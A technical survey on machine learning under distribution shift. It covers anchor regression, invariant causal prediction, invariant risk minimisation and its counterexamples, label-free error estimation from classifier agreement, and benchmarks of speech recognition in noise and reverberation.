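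A numerical example from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, fits this story. Let $A$ be the setting (+1 or −1), $H$ the hidden dirt, $X$ the detergent and $Y$ the cleaning time, all measured as differences from their averages:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

where $H$ and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. A unit of detergent adds one minute. Least squares gives $\mathbb{E}[XY]/\mathbb{E}[X^2] = 5/3$, because it attributes some of the effect of dirt to detergent. The instrument provides a different moment condition, $\mathbb{E}[A(Y - bX)] = 0$, whose solution is $b = \mathbb{E}[AY]/\mathbb{E}[AX] = 1$, the causal coefficient. The coin toss guarantees that the setting is unrelated to dirt. But the developer must argue from knowledge of the machine that the setting affects time only through detergent,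 since these data cannot confirm it.

### Anchor regression

The causal coefficient is not always the best predictor. While the robot chooses its own dose, a large dose is a sign of dirt, and least squares exploits this. If a new site raises every dose by a fixed amount, the extra detergent no longer indicates dirt. Anchor regression is a compromise between the two coefficients. Let $r = Y - bX$ be the residual and $r_A$ the part of it that is linearly predictable from $A$, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the anchor. The method chooses the $b$ that minimises

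$$\mathbb{E}[(r - r_A)^2] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_A^2]$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. As $\gamma$ grows, the solution approaches the instrumental variable estimate. In the example it is $b = (\gamma + 4)/(\gamma + 2)$, which gives the following mean squared errors at a new site:

| Detergent added at the new site | Least squares ($b$ = 1.67) | Anchor regression, $\gamma$ = 5 ($b$ = 1.29) | Causal coefficient ($b$ = 1) |
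|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error however much the dose changes, but it is the best of the three only for large changes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that the anchor objective equals the worst mean squared error over all shifts up to a certain size, in the directions the anchor moved the variables during training. With $\gamma = 5$, the guarantee covers changes in dose of up to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. The guarantee requires a linear system but not a valid instrument. If the dispenser setting also slows the robot directly, the developer can no longer recover the causal coefficient, but the guarantee still holds for shifts like those the setting produced.

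Shifts in other directions can reverse the ranking. If the new site is dirtier by $t$ units and the dispenser is unchanged, the causal coefficient underestimates cleaning times by $2t$ on average, and least squares by only $1.33t$. A developer therefore needs some idea of what is likely to change.

### Invariant causal prediction

Often the developer has no instrument but does have data from several sites, which this literature calls environments. If an input causes the output, its relation to the output should be the same at every site, whereas a shortcut may be strong at one and weak at another. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this into a statistical procedure. They assume that in every environment $e$

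$$Y^e = \mu + \gamma^* \cdot X^e + \varepsilon^e$$

where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ always has the same distribution and is independent of the inputs with non-zero coefficients. Call this set of inputs $S^*$. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if the environments differ through interventions on variables other than $Y$ and no hidden variable interferes. The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether a regression on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual variance in all environments.
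2. Discard the subsets that fail the test at significance level $\alpha$.
3. Select the inputs that belong to every remaining subset.

With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the selected inputs all belong to $S^*$. This is because $S^*$ passes the test with at least that probability, and when it does, any input common to all passing subsets must be in $S^*$. The guarantee holds for any number of environments, but the procedure may select no inputs. With only one environment, for example, even the empty subset passes, so the procedure selects nothing.

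Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example in which the procedure is too strict. An input $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes a second input $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A regression on $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 in both. A regression on both inputs has coefficients $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which put almost all the weight on $X_2$ and differ between environments. Least squares on the pooled data gives $X_2$ a coefficient of about 0.94. In the first environment its mean squared error is 0.92, against 10 for the causal rule. But if $X_2$ comes from a sensor that gets stuck at zero, the pooled rule's error rises to 18.8, while the causal rule's stays at 10. If the sensor gets stuck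 at a large value instead, the pooled rule's error grows without limit as that value increases.

Invariant causal prediction cannot select $X_1$ here because the variance of the noise in $Y$ also differs in each environment, so with enough data the test rejects even the correct subset. The method is also limited to selecting among measured variables. In an image these are the pixels, and no subset of them causes the label.

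### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn the right variables instead of selecting them. A network $\Phi$ converts the raw input into a representation, and a classifier $w$ makes the prediction from it. Arjovsky and colleagues require that the same $w$ be the best possible classifier on this representation in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e$$

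Here $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$. A representation that includes a shortcut should violate the constraint, because the best weight for the shortcut varies between environments. Solving the problem exactly is difficult, since checking each constraint is itself a training run. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

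The penalty is zero if multiplying the output by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the risk in any environment.

The standard test uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to distinguish 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and calculated the solutions exactly. Ordinary training follows colour and is wrong 90% of the time in the test. IRM and its practical version both follow shape.

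### Counterexamples to IRM

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that a combination of shortcuts can look invariant. Suppose a model must distinguish camels ($y = +1$) from cows ($y = -1$) using one feature of the animal's shape and two of the background. Each feature follows a bell curve with variance 1 around a mean that depends on $y$:

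| Environment | Shape | Background 1 | Background 2 | Sum of backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | $y$ | $2y$ | $y$ | $3y$ |
| Training B | $y$ | $y$ | $2y$ | $3y$ |
| In use | $y$ | $-2y$ | $-y$ | $-3y$ |

Each background feature varies between the training environments, but their sum does not. The best classifier on the sum is therefore the same in both environments and satisfies IRM's constraint. Its training error rate is 1.7%, against 15.9% for a classifier that uses only shape, so minimizing training error under that constraint favors the sum. In use, however, the classifier on the sum is wrong 98.3% of the time. A third training environment in which both background features had mean $y$ would show that the sum can vary, because its mean would then be $2y$.

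In Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model, with unlimited data, the classifier that uses only invariant features is the best solution to the IRM problem if and only if there are more environments than background features. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a related sufficient condition and were more optimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. But Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition is hard to meet for photographs, because they have many background features and most datasets have few environments.

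For nonlinear models the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the background on inputs close to those of the training environments and uses it everywhere else. When there are many background features, the predictor ignores the background on nearly all the training data, so the IRM penalty is tiny. But on nearly all inputs from even a moderately different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor. If the relation between background and label is reversed there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The theorem proves that this predictor exists and scores almost the same as a good one on the practical objective, but not that training would find it.

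Kamath and colleagues note that this construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them. In their own two-bit problem, all four inputs occur in every environment, yet the practical version of IRM can still fail. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test. The test loss (half the squared error) was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the simplified form of IRM on which IRMv1 is based. All three predictors gave the same yes-or-no answers, so they differed only in how confident they were. The simplified constraint requires only that rescaling the output would not help, and a predictor can satisfy it while still using colour. Kamath and colleagues proved that for some problems even infinitely many training environments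 do not prevent this.

IRM holds the average label for each value of the representation constant across environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes the reverse, holding the average representation for each label constant. On a synthetic regression task, its method had a test risk of 0.46, the same as a predictor that was given the right features. Ordinary training had a risk of 1.37, and the better of two versions of IRMv1 had 0.62. The new condition fixes some of IRM's failures on small problems, but it is also an assumption, which would be false if the causal features themselves looked different at the new site.

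### Estimating error without labels

The methods so far try to predict well after a shift. Unsupervised risk estimation has the more modest aim of estimating a model's error using only unlabelled data from the new setting. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian posed the problem formally in 2010, but the main idea goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. If several predictors make independent errors, we can work out how often they are right from how often they agree.

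Suppose three classifiers each assign recordings to one of two equally common classes. Their errors are independent given the true class and equally likely in both classes. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy of classifier $i$. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$p_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1 - a_i)(1 - a_j)$$

Setting $c_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, simplifies this to

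$$2p_{ij} - 1 = c_i c_j$$

Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of recordings, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then $c_1c_2 = 0.48$, $c_1c_3 = 0.32$ and $c_2c_3 = 0.24$. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only $c_1$:

$$c_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64, \qquad c_1 = 0.8$$

So $c_2 = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6$ and $c_3 = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4$. This gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% without any labeled recordings.

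The equations have a second solution, in which every $c_i$ is negative and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Both solutions give the same agreement rates, so the developer must assume that the classifiers are better than chance. Two classifiers would not be enough to determine the accuracies, because an agreement rate of 74% is consistent with accuracies of 100% and 74%, about 85% each, or a range of pairs in between.

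The independence assumption can fail badly. Suppose that at a new site some recordings contain noise that misleads all three classifiers at once, while on the others they perform as before. With noise in 10% of recordings, the true accuracies fall to 81%, 72% and 63%. But the classifiers always agree on the noisy recordings, so their agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, and the same algebra gives higher estimates than before:

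| Share of recordings that mislead all three | True accuracies | Estimated accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| 10% | 81%, 72%, 63% | 90%, 83%, 74% |
| 30% | 63%, 56%, 49% | 92%, 88%, 81% |

The estimates move in the wrong direction, which is dangerous for a safety check. Adding a fourth classifier provides a way to test for independence, which would require $c_1c_2 \times c_3c_4$, $c_1c_3 \times c_2c_4$ and $c_1c_4 \times c_2c_3$ to be equal. If the fourth classifier is right 60% of the time and 10% of recordings are noisy, the products computed from the agreement rates are 0.092, 0.081 and 0.077, so a large sample would show that independence fails. If all four classifiers were equally accurate, however, the products would be equal despite the noise, and the check would miss the problem.

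### From accuracy to general losses

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extended the idea to a single model and to losses that take confidence into account. They assume that the input has three parts, or views, that are independent given the true label, and that the loss is a sum of one term per view plus a term that does not depend on the label:

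$$\ell(x, y) = A(x) - f_1(x_1, y) - f_2(x_2, y) - f_3(x_3, y)$$

Let $\pi_j$ be the share of label $j$ in the new setting, and let $(M_v)_{ij}$ be the average of $f_v(x_v, i)$ when the true label is $j$. This matrix describes how strongly view $v$ favours answer $i$ when $j$ is correct. Independence implies that averages of products across views depend only on these unknowns. For two views $v$ and $u$, with $h_v$ the list of values of $f_v$ for all possible answers,

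$$\mathbb{E}[h_v h_u^\top] = M_v\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,M_u^\top$$

A similar equation holds for all three views together. The left-hand sides require no labels, so the developer can estimate them, solve for $M_v$ and $\pi$, and compute

$$R_{p^*} = \mathbb{E}[A(x)] - \sum_j \pi_j \sum_v (M_v)_{jj}$$

The number of unlabelled examples this requires depends on the number of labels, not the size of the model. It also grows when a label is rare or when the views barely distinguish two labels. As in the three-classifier example, a swap of labels is undetectable, because the inputs would not change if "0" and "1" exchanged meanings. The method therefore reports the lowest risk among all ways of matching the labels.

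Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on composite handwritten digits. They built each one by choosing a digit, drawing three images of it at random and taking every third pixel from each, which made the three views independent. They trained a model on 10,000 of these composites and then dimmed the test images by varying amounts. The estimated risk stayed close to the true risk at every level of dimming. The experiment confirms that the algebra works on finite data, but natural images do not have independent views.

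Later estimators replaced independence with other assumptions or extended it to other tasks. One alternative assumption is that, for each label, the model's losses follow a bell curve. *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (2010) had already trained classifiers by minimising a risk estimated without labels, and they learned to tell the digit 1 from the digit 2 accurately. *Unsupervised Ensemble Regression* (2017) extends the independence idea to numerical predictions, but the developer must know something about the level and scale of the true values. *Seed Word Selection for Weakly-Supervised Text Classification with Unsupervised Error Estimation* (2021) notes that several early estimators assume known class frequencies or independent errors, assumptions that most real datasets and classifiers do not meet.

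### Weaker contracts

A software component usually has a contract guaranteeing that if the input meets certain conditions, the output will too. Léon Bottou proposed in a 2015 talk that machine learning systems should have contracts as well. Steinhardt and Liang call the usual machine learning contract weak because it guarantees a test error close to the training error only if the training and test settings are similar. Partially specified models relax this condition by requiring the training and test distributions to match only in the features about which the model makes assumptions.

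| Method | What must hold in the new setting | What may change | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | the whole distribution is the same | nothing | the error rate |
| Regression with $\mathbb{E}[v \mid x] = 0$ | same coefficients, noise averaging zero at each $x$ | input frequencies, shape of the noise | the best coefficients for squared error |
| Anchor regression | same linear system | variables shift in the anchor's directions, up to a set size | the lowest worst-case squared error |
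| Invariant causal prediction | same relation between the causes and the output | everything else about the inputs | a prediction rule that stays valid, if the method finds all the causes |
| Three-view risk estimation | views independent given the label, labels not swapped | everything else, including $p(y \mid x)$ | an estimate of the risk |

Three-view risk estimation allows the largest shifts because it promises the least: it measures the error but does not reduce it.

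A weaker condition is not necessarily easier to check. A developer can compare input frequencies at two sites directly, but cannot observe whether errors are independent given a label that nobody has recorded. A guarantee that depends on such a condition is useful when the developer has a reason to believe the condition holds, for example because a coin toss set the dispenser or because three sensors have unrelated sources of noise.

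### Scaling beyond simple cases

The computation needed to search for invariant inputs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Invariant causal prediction tests every subset, about a million for 20 inputs and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, proved that the problem is hard even for linear models with only two environments and all variances and correlations known exactly. Deciding whether any set of inputs has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which most researchers believe no fast algorithm exists. This holds even when the data determine a unique answer. The obstacle is computation rather than data, since a 2024 method needs about as little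 data as ordinary regression but takes exponential time.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Gu and colleagues also propose a method that is fast when the inputs have a simple enough structure. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \mathbb{E}\left[(Y^e - \beta \cdot X^e)^2\right] + \gamma \sum_j w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. The weight $w_k(j)$ is large if including input $j$ makes the best predictions differ between environments, and $k$ limits how many combinations the method examines. With $\gamma = 0$ this is least squares on the pooled data, and with a large enough $\gamma$ it gives the causal solution, provided that $k$ is large enough for the structure of the inputs. Values in between keep some of the predictive power of unstable inputs. If 95% of cows appear on grass in one training environment and 70% in another, for example,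 a strictly invariant model ignores the grass, even though it would help at any new site where more than half the cows stand on it.

Anchor regression takes little computation, because it amounts to least squares on transformed data, but it uses less information about the environments. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives a linear example in which the anchor is a label for the environment, and the method does not reach the causal coefficients however large $\gamma$ becomes. This happens because the penalty compares only the average residuals of the environments. With two environments, this gives one equation, which cannot determine the coefficients of several inputs.

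For images and speech, the model must also learn which variables to treat as causes, and the linear guarantees do not cover this step. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend their theorem to nonlinear representations but could not. The counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that an extension would need further assumptions about the environments or the network.

Risk estimation can handle large models and even sequences. Steinhardt and Liang extended it to hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state depends only on the one before, so the past, present and future of a recording can serve as the three views. But the independence assumption becomes less plausible when several large networks learn from the same data, because they can learn the same shortcuts. If three detectors of synthetic speech all relied on the opening silence, trimming it would make them fail together, and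 their agreement would make them look accurate. Practical accuracy estimators for neural networks therefore often use other signals, such as the model's own confidence.

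## Controlled experiments: speech recognition in noise and reverberation

In speech recognition, experimenters can create a distribution shift of known size. They add a chosen amount of noise or echo to a transcribed recording and run the recogniser again. The words stay the same, so this is a covariate shift by construction, and the original transcript still applies.

### How noise and echo change a recording

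A microphone held close to the mouth picks up mostly direct sound, which travels in a straight line. From across a room it also picks up reverberation, which is sound that arrives later after bouncing off walls and furniture. Reverberation smears each speech sound over hundreds of milliseconds, so the tail of a loud vowel can cover the quiet consonant after it. It is usually measured by the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. Noise hides weak consonants first. Both problems get worse with distance because the direct sound becomes fainter while the reflections and the noise stay about as loud.

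To reproduce a room, experimenters use its impulse response $h$, which is what the microphone would record if someone made a single very short click where the speaker stands. Speech is in effect a rapid series of clicks of different strengths, so adding up the response to each one gives the speech as it would sound in that room. Engineers call this operation convolution and write it $*$. With clean speech $s$ and noise $n$, the simulated recording is

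$$y(t) = (h * s)(t) + g\,n(t)$$

The gain $g$ sets the SNR. For speech without echo, Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, derive

$$g = \frac{\mathrm{RMS}(s)}{\mathrm{RMS}(n)}\,10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

where RMS (root mean square) is a measure of a signal's average strength. If the speech and the noise start out equally strong, the gain is 1 for an SNR of 0 dB, 0.56 for 5 dB and 0.1 for 20 dB.

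Two recordings with the same stated SNR can differ a lot. If half of a clip is silence, for example, the speech energy averaged over the whole clip is 3 dB lower than the energy while the person is talking, so it matters which of the two the experimenter used. The type of noise matters even more. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026), in *Oído*, mixed 300 audiobook recordings with several kinds of background sound and compared small recognisers, including their own and the smallest English version of OpenAI's Whisper:

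| Condition | WER, Oído (most accurate version) | WER, Whisper tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| Car, 5 dB | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Kitchen, 5 dB | 3.3% | 7.5% |
| Cafeteria, 5 dB | 7.2% | 12.3% |
| Four other people talking, 5 dB | 25.9% | 35.9% |
| Reverberation time of 0.8 s, no noise | 12.4% | 22.5% |

Car noise is mostly low-pitched, so it covers little of the speech. Other voices occupy the same frequencies as the speaker's, and the recogniser may transcribe their words by mistake.

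Mixing noise into speech recorded in a quiet studio does not reproduce how people raise their voices and pronounce words differently in noisy places.

A high word error rate in noise is only partly caused by distribution shift. Noise can also destroy the information that distinguishes two words, and then no training data would help. A matched-condition baseline, which is a model trained on the same conditions as the test, helps separate these two causes. If a general model does worse than the matched one, better training data could probably close that gap. The matched model's own errors have other causes, such as difficult audio or the limits of the model.

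### Training on many conditions

*Multi-Style Training for Robust Isolated-Word Speech Recognition* (Lippmann, Martin and Paul, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 1987) was an early test of training on varied speech. The researchers wanted a recogniser of single words to work for people under stress or in loud noise, without training data from those conditions. They had each talker say every word once each in a normal, fast, clear, loud and questioning voice, instead of five times in a normal voice. They then tested the recogniser on normal speech and on speech from people who were doing a demanding task or hearing loud noise through earphones. Multi-style training cut the average error rate by more than half with the same number of training examples.

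Aurora-2, a benchmark of spoken digits with added noise that Hirsch and Pearce published in 2000, applied the same idea to background noise. The same recogniser was trained once on clean digits and once on a mixture of clean digits and digits with four types of noise. For those four types, the average error rate at signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 20 dB was about 39% with clean training and 12% with mixed training. For four other types, absent from both training sets, the rates were about 44% and 14%. Most of the benefit therefore carried over to new noises, although the vocabulary was tiny.

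By 2015, Baidu was doing this on a much larger scale. It trained a neural network called Deep Speech 2 on about 12,000 hours of English and added noise to a random 40% of the recordings. On sentences read aloud in real noisy places, the network's WER was about 22%, against 12% for human transcribers. On clean versions of the test, both had a WER of about 3 to 4%. The network's predecessor had a WER of 68% on the noisy recordings, but Deep Speech 2 also had a different architecture and more data, so noise augmentation explains only part of the improvement.

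### General training against matched training

Noise is only one of the differences between speech datasets, which also differ in microphones, vocabulary and style of speaking. Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, measured how well one type of network transferred between five public datasets. They trained a separate model on each dataset and a joint model on all five, about 4,500 hours in total. These are the WERs without a language model to correct the output:

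| Test set | Model trained on that dataset only | Model trained on audiobooks only | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, clean part) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 11.7% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| TED talks | 7.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Volunteers' recordings (Common Voice) | 15.4% | 29.9% | 13.2% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 6.9% | 27.6% | 5.8% |

The audiobook model was excellent on audiobooks but ten times worse on telephone calls. The joint model beat each specialised model on that model's own test set, partly because it had more data. The joint model had trained on all five datasets, so it had not yet been tested on a new distribution.

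For that, the researchers used videos from social media, which none of these models had seen. As a matched baseline, they trained a model on 5,000 hours of such videos. They divided the test videos into clean, noisy and extreme:

| Training data | Clean | Noisy | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks only | 28.5% | 37.6% | 50.3% |
| TED talks only | 24.1% | 32.0% | 44.1% |
| All five datasets | 16.0% | 22.4% | 32.9% |
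| All five, plus artificial noise and echo | 15.6% | 21.5% | 32.7% |
| 5,000 hours of similar videos (matched) | 14.6% | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Training on many datasets removed most of the gap between the audiobook model and the matched one. The remaining gap grew with the difficulty of the audio, from 1 point on clean videos to nearly 5 on extreme ones. Even the matched model got more than a quarter of the words wrong on the extreme videos.

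OpenAI took the same approach much further with Whisper in 2022, training it on 680,000 hours of web audio with existing transcripts. Radford and colleagues compared it with a model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. Both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test set, but on a range of other English datasets Whisper averaged 12.8% and the other model 29.3%. The researchers also added pub noise to LibriSpeech recordings. Many of the models trained on LibriSpeech did better than Whisper when the noise was faint, but all of them did worse than Whisper when the SNR was below 10 dB.

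### FFASR: one acoustic factor at a time

*FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, September 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test. The name stands for far-field automatic speech recognition, or recognition at a distance from the microphone. Fifteen people each read 80 English sentences in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs almost all sound. The researchers discarded recordings with slips or defects and kept 889 of them.

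They then simulated 14 furnished rooms, including living spaces, offices, classrooms and restaurants. The talker was 4 metres from the microphone on average. The simulator solved the equations for sound waves up to 2 kHz, which captures how low-pitched sound bends around objects and resonates between walls. Above 2 kHz, it used a simpler method that treats sound as rays and ignores these effects. Each scene also contained one or two noise sources, each with its own impulse response, and electronic noise from the recording device.

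The researchers measured the SNR at the simulated microphone, and only while the person was talking. They kept recordings in three ranges and discarded those in between. All conditions used the same talkers and sentences and drew on the same random choices of noise. The results for 15 leading open systems were:

| Condition | Mean WER | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close up, no room or noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
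| High SNR (14 dB or more) | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle SNR (8 to 12 dB) | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Low SNR (−2 to 6 dB) | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |
| Moving talker, high SNR | 11.5% | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| Moving talker, middle SNR | 23.2% | 15.3% | 32.3% |
| Moving talker, low SNR | 43.5% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| Office, measured echo | 29.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| Office, simulated echo | 27.7% | 18.6% | 42.6% |

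The mean WER was more than nine times as high at low SNR as it was close up. The gap between the best and worst systems was 1.6 points close up and almost 29 points at low SNR.

These comparisons do not fully separate noise from echo. The step from close up to high SNR adds both echo and mild noise, so it does not measure the effect of either one alone. The low-SNR recordings may also have more echo than the others, because a talker far from the microphone produces both a lower SNR and more echo. This could account for some of the rise from 10.1% to 41.3%.

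Movement had a small effect, adding 1.3 points at high SNR, 2.7 in the middle range and 2.2 at low SNR. Saini and colleagues had expected the effect to keep growing as the SNR fell. They suggest that at low SNR the noise already causes most of the errors, which leaves fewer for movement to add. The moving and stationary recordings covered the same SNR ranges but were not matched one for one, so these differences are approximate.

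The office pair was a check on the simulator. The researchers measured 44 impulse responses in a real office with bare brick walls, with furniture and with absorbing panels. The reverberation time ranged from about 0.9 seconds with bare walls to 0.3 with panels. They applied the measured responses and simulated versions of them to the same clean speech. The two WERs differed by 1.7 points on average, but by 12.7 points for one less robust system. This is good evidence that the simulator reproduces the echo of that office. The comparison cannot show whether the test as a whole predicts performance there, because nobody spoke in the office.

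FFASR has other limits. The speech is read aloud, so it lacks the hesitations and interruptions of conversation. Thirteen of the 15 talkers are not native speakers of English. Their accents caused few errors close up, but an unfamiliar accent may be harder to follow in noise, so the low-SNR error rates could be too high for native speakers. Every recording has a single channel, whereas many smart speakers use several microphones to focus on one direction. The leaderboard excludes closed commercial systems because testing them would mean sending the private recordings to another company. All but one of the authors work for Treble Technologies, which sells the simulation software, so an independent check in more rooms would be valuable.

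### Invented text

The smallest Whisper models did much worse than the 15 systems in the table. At low SNR, Whisper base had a WER of 117% and Whisper tiny 137%, although both are below 10% on ordinary clean speech. Whisper tiny made 137 errors for every 100 words spoken, and at most 100 of those can be missed or replaced words, so it must have added at least 37 words that nobody said. Saini and colleagues found repeated phrases and whole made-up sentences in the output where the audio contained only noise or very faint speech.

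Whisper generates its transcript one piece at a time, and each piece depends on both the audio and the text so far. When the audio provides little information, the text so far can determine what comes next, and the result is fluent text that was not spoken. This error is harder for a reader to notice than a garbled word, and WER does not measure the recogniser's confidence in the incorrect words.

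Low SNR alone does not always have this effect. In the tests by Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez, the English version of Whisper tiny had a WER of only 35.9% with four other voices at 5 dB. Those recordings came from audiobooks and had no added echo, whereas FFASR combined noise, echo and mostly non-native speech. The comparison suggests that combined difficulties can be far worse than each one separately, but the experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

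### Other distortions and closed systems

Two other benchmarks fill some of the gaps in FFASR. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers in 114 scenarios, including noise, echo, accents, changes of speed and recordings of real meetings and dinner parties. NVIDIA's Canary-1B, which then led the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking based on several speech datasets, came fifth in this benchmark. Whisper large-v2, tenth on the leaderboard, came first.

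Echo was an important part of the difference. Canary was better on clean speech, with a WER of 6.0% against Whisper's 8.0%. Shah and colleagues scored the other scenarios by how much the WER rose, with extra weight for errors on mild distortions. The scores for noise were close, at 4.4 for Canary and 3.1 for Whisper, but for echo and room acoustics they were 15.3 and 4.5. The SNR never fell below 10 dB when environmental noise was added, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the range in which errors were most common in FFASR.

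OpenAI did not add artificial noise or echo when it trained Whisper, so Shah and colleagues suggest that its training audio from the web already contained many acoustic environments. Two older families of models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, did badly on accents, echo and recordings of social gatherings despite pretraining on 60,000 hours of speech, mostly audiobooks. Across all the models, robustness was only weakly related to the number of training hours and more strongly related to the number of parameters. Because the finished models differ in many respects, comparing them cannot establish why one is more robust than another.

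For *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) tested 40 recognisers, including commercial systems, in July 2026. The researchers, who work for the voice AI company Hume AI, collected about 17 hours of speech and kept the recordings private. Most of the speech came from recorded two-person conversations, while the clips with accents, emotional speech or background sound came from online videos. At least three people checked each transcript. ElevenLabs Scribe, a closed system, did best overall, with an average WER of 6.7% over four kinds of difficult speech. The best open system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, averaged 7.4%. For the ten best systems, WER was between 2.6% and 4.0% with background music but between 12.5% and 19.5% with noise such as crowds, traffic and restaurants.

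So noise also causes problems beyond open systems and simulated rooms. The results cannot be compared exactly with FFASR's, because Ayllon and colleagues did not report the SNR of their clips. The music may simply have been quieter than the noise. The samples were also small, with 315 clips for noise and 145 for music.

### Which training noise helps

Adding artificial noise to training data is useful only if it helps a model handle sounds that were not in that data. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez adapted a small recogniser to transcribe speech as it arrives. Fine-tuning it on clean read speech raised its mean WER over clean speech and 13 noisy or reverberant conditions from 7.5% to 8.9%. Further training with added noise, music, voices and simulated echo lowered the mean to 6.2%. On clean speech alone, the final model's WER was 3.4%, compared with 3.3% for the original model. The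 test noises came from different recordings than the training noises, so the improvement was not limited to the noises used in training. But the rooms were simulated in both training and testing, so the experiment did not test the model on real echo.

Likhomanenko and colleagues did test on recordings from real rooms. They trained their joint model further with noise added to 40% of the recordings and echo to 20%. On dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, the WER fell from 56.9% to 51.7%. On noisy social media videos, it fell by only 0.9 points, as the earlier table shows. The joint model had already been trained on varied speech, so adding artificial noise may have helped less.

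The type of noise matters here too. Patel and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper and another model, SeamlessM4T, to translate English speech into Hindi, using 50 hours of speech with either no added noise or one of four kinds of noise. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, so higher is better:

| Noise in training | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|
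| None | 34.2 | 47.6 |
| Gaussian (a steady hiss) | 30.0 | 46.5 |
| Pink (a deeper, steady hiss) | 34.0 | 47.6 |
| Recordings of 12 real environments | 35.6 | 49.0 |
| Simulated versions of such environments | 35.5 | 49.0 |

Steady hiss was useless or harmful, while simulated noise worked as well as real recordings. The simulator copied the average spectrum of each environment, then added changes in loudness, sudden sounds and background chatter. In a separate comparison, the chatter raised SeamlessM4T's translation score on noisy speech from 46.5 to 47.9, which fits the evidence that other voices are the hardest kind of noise. Because the simulator was fitted to recordings of real environments, the result does not show that simulation works for environments nobody has recorded. Translation quality also may not respond to noise exactly as WER does.

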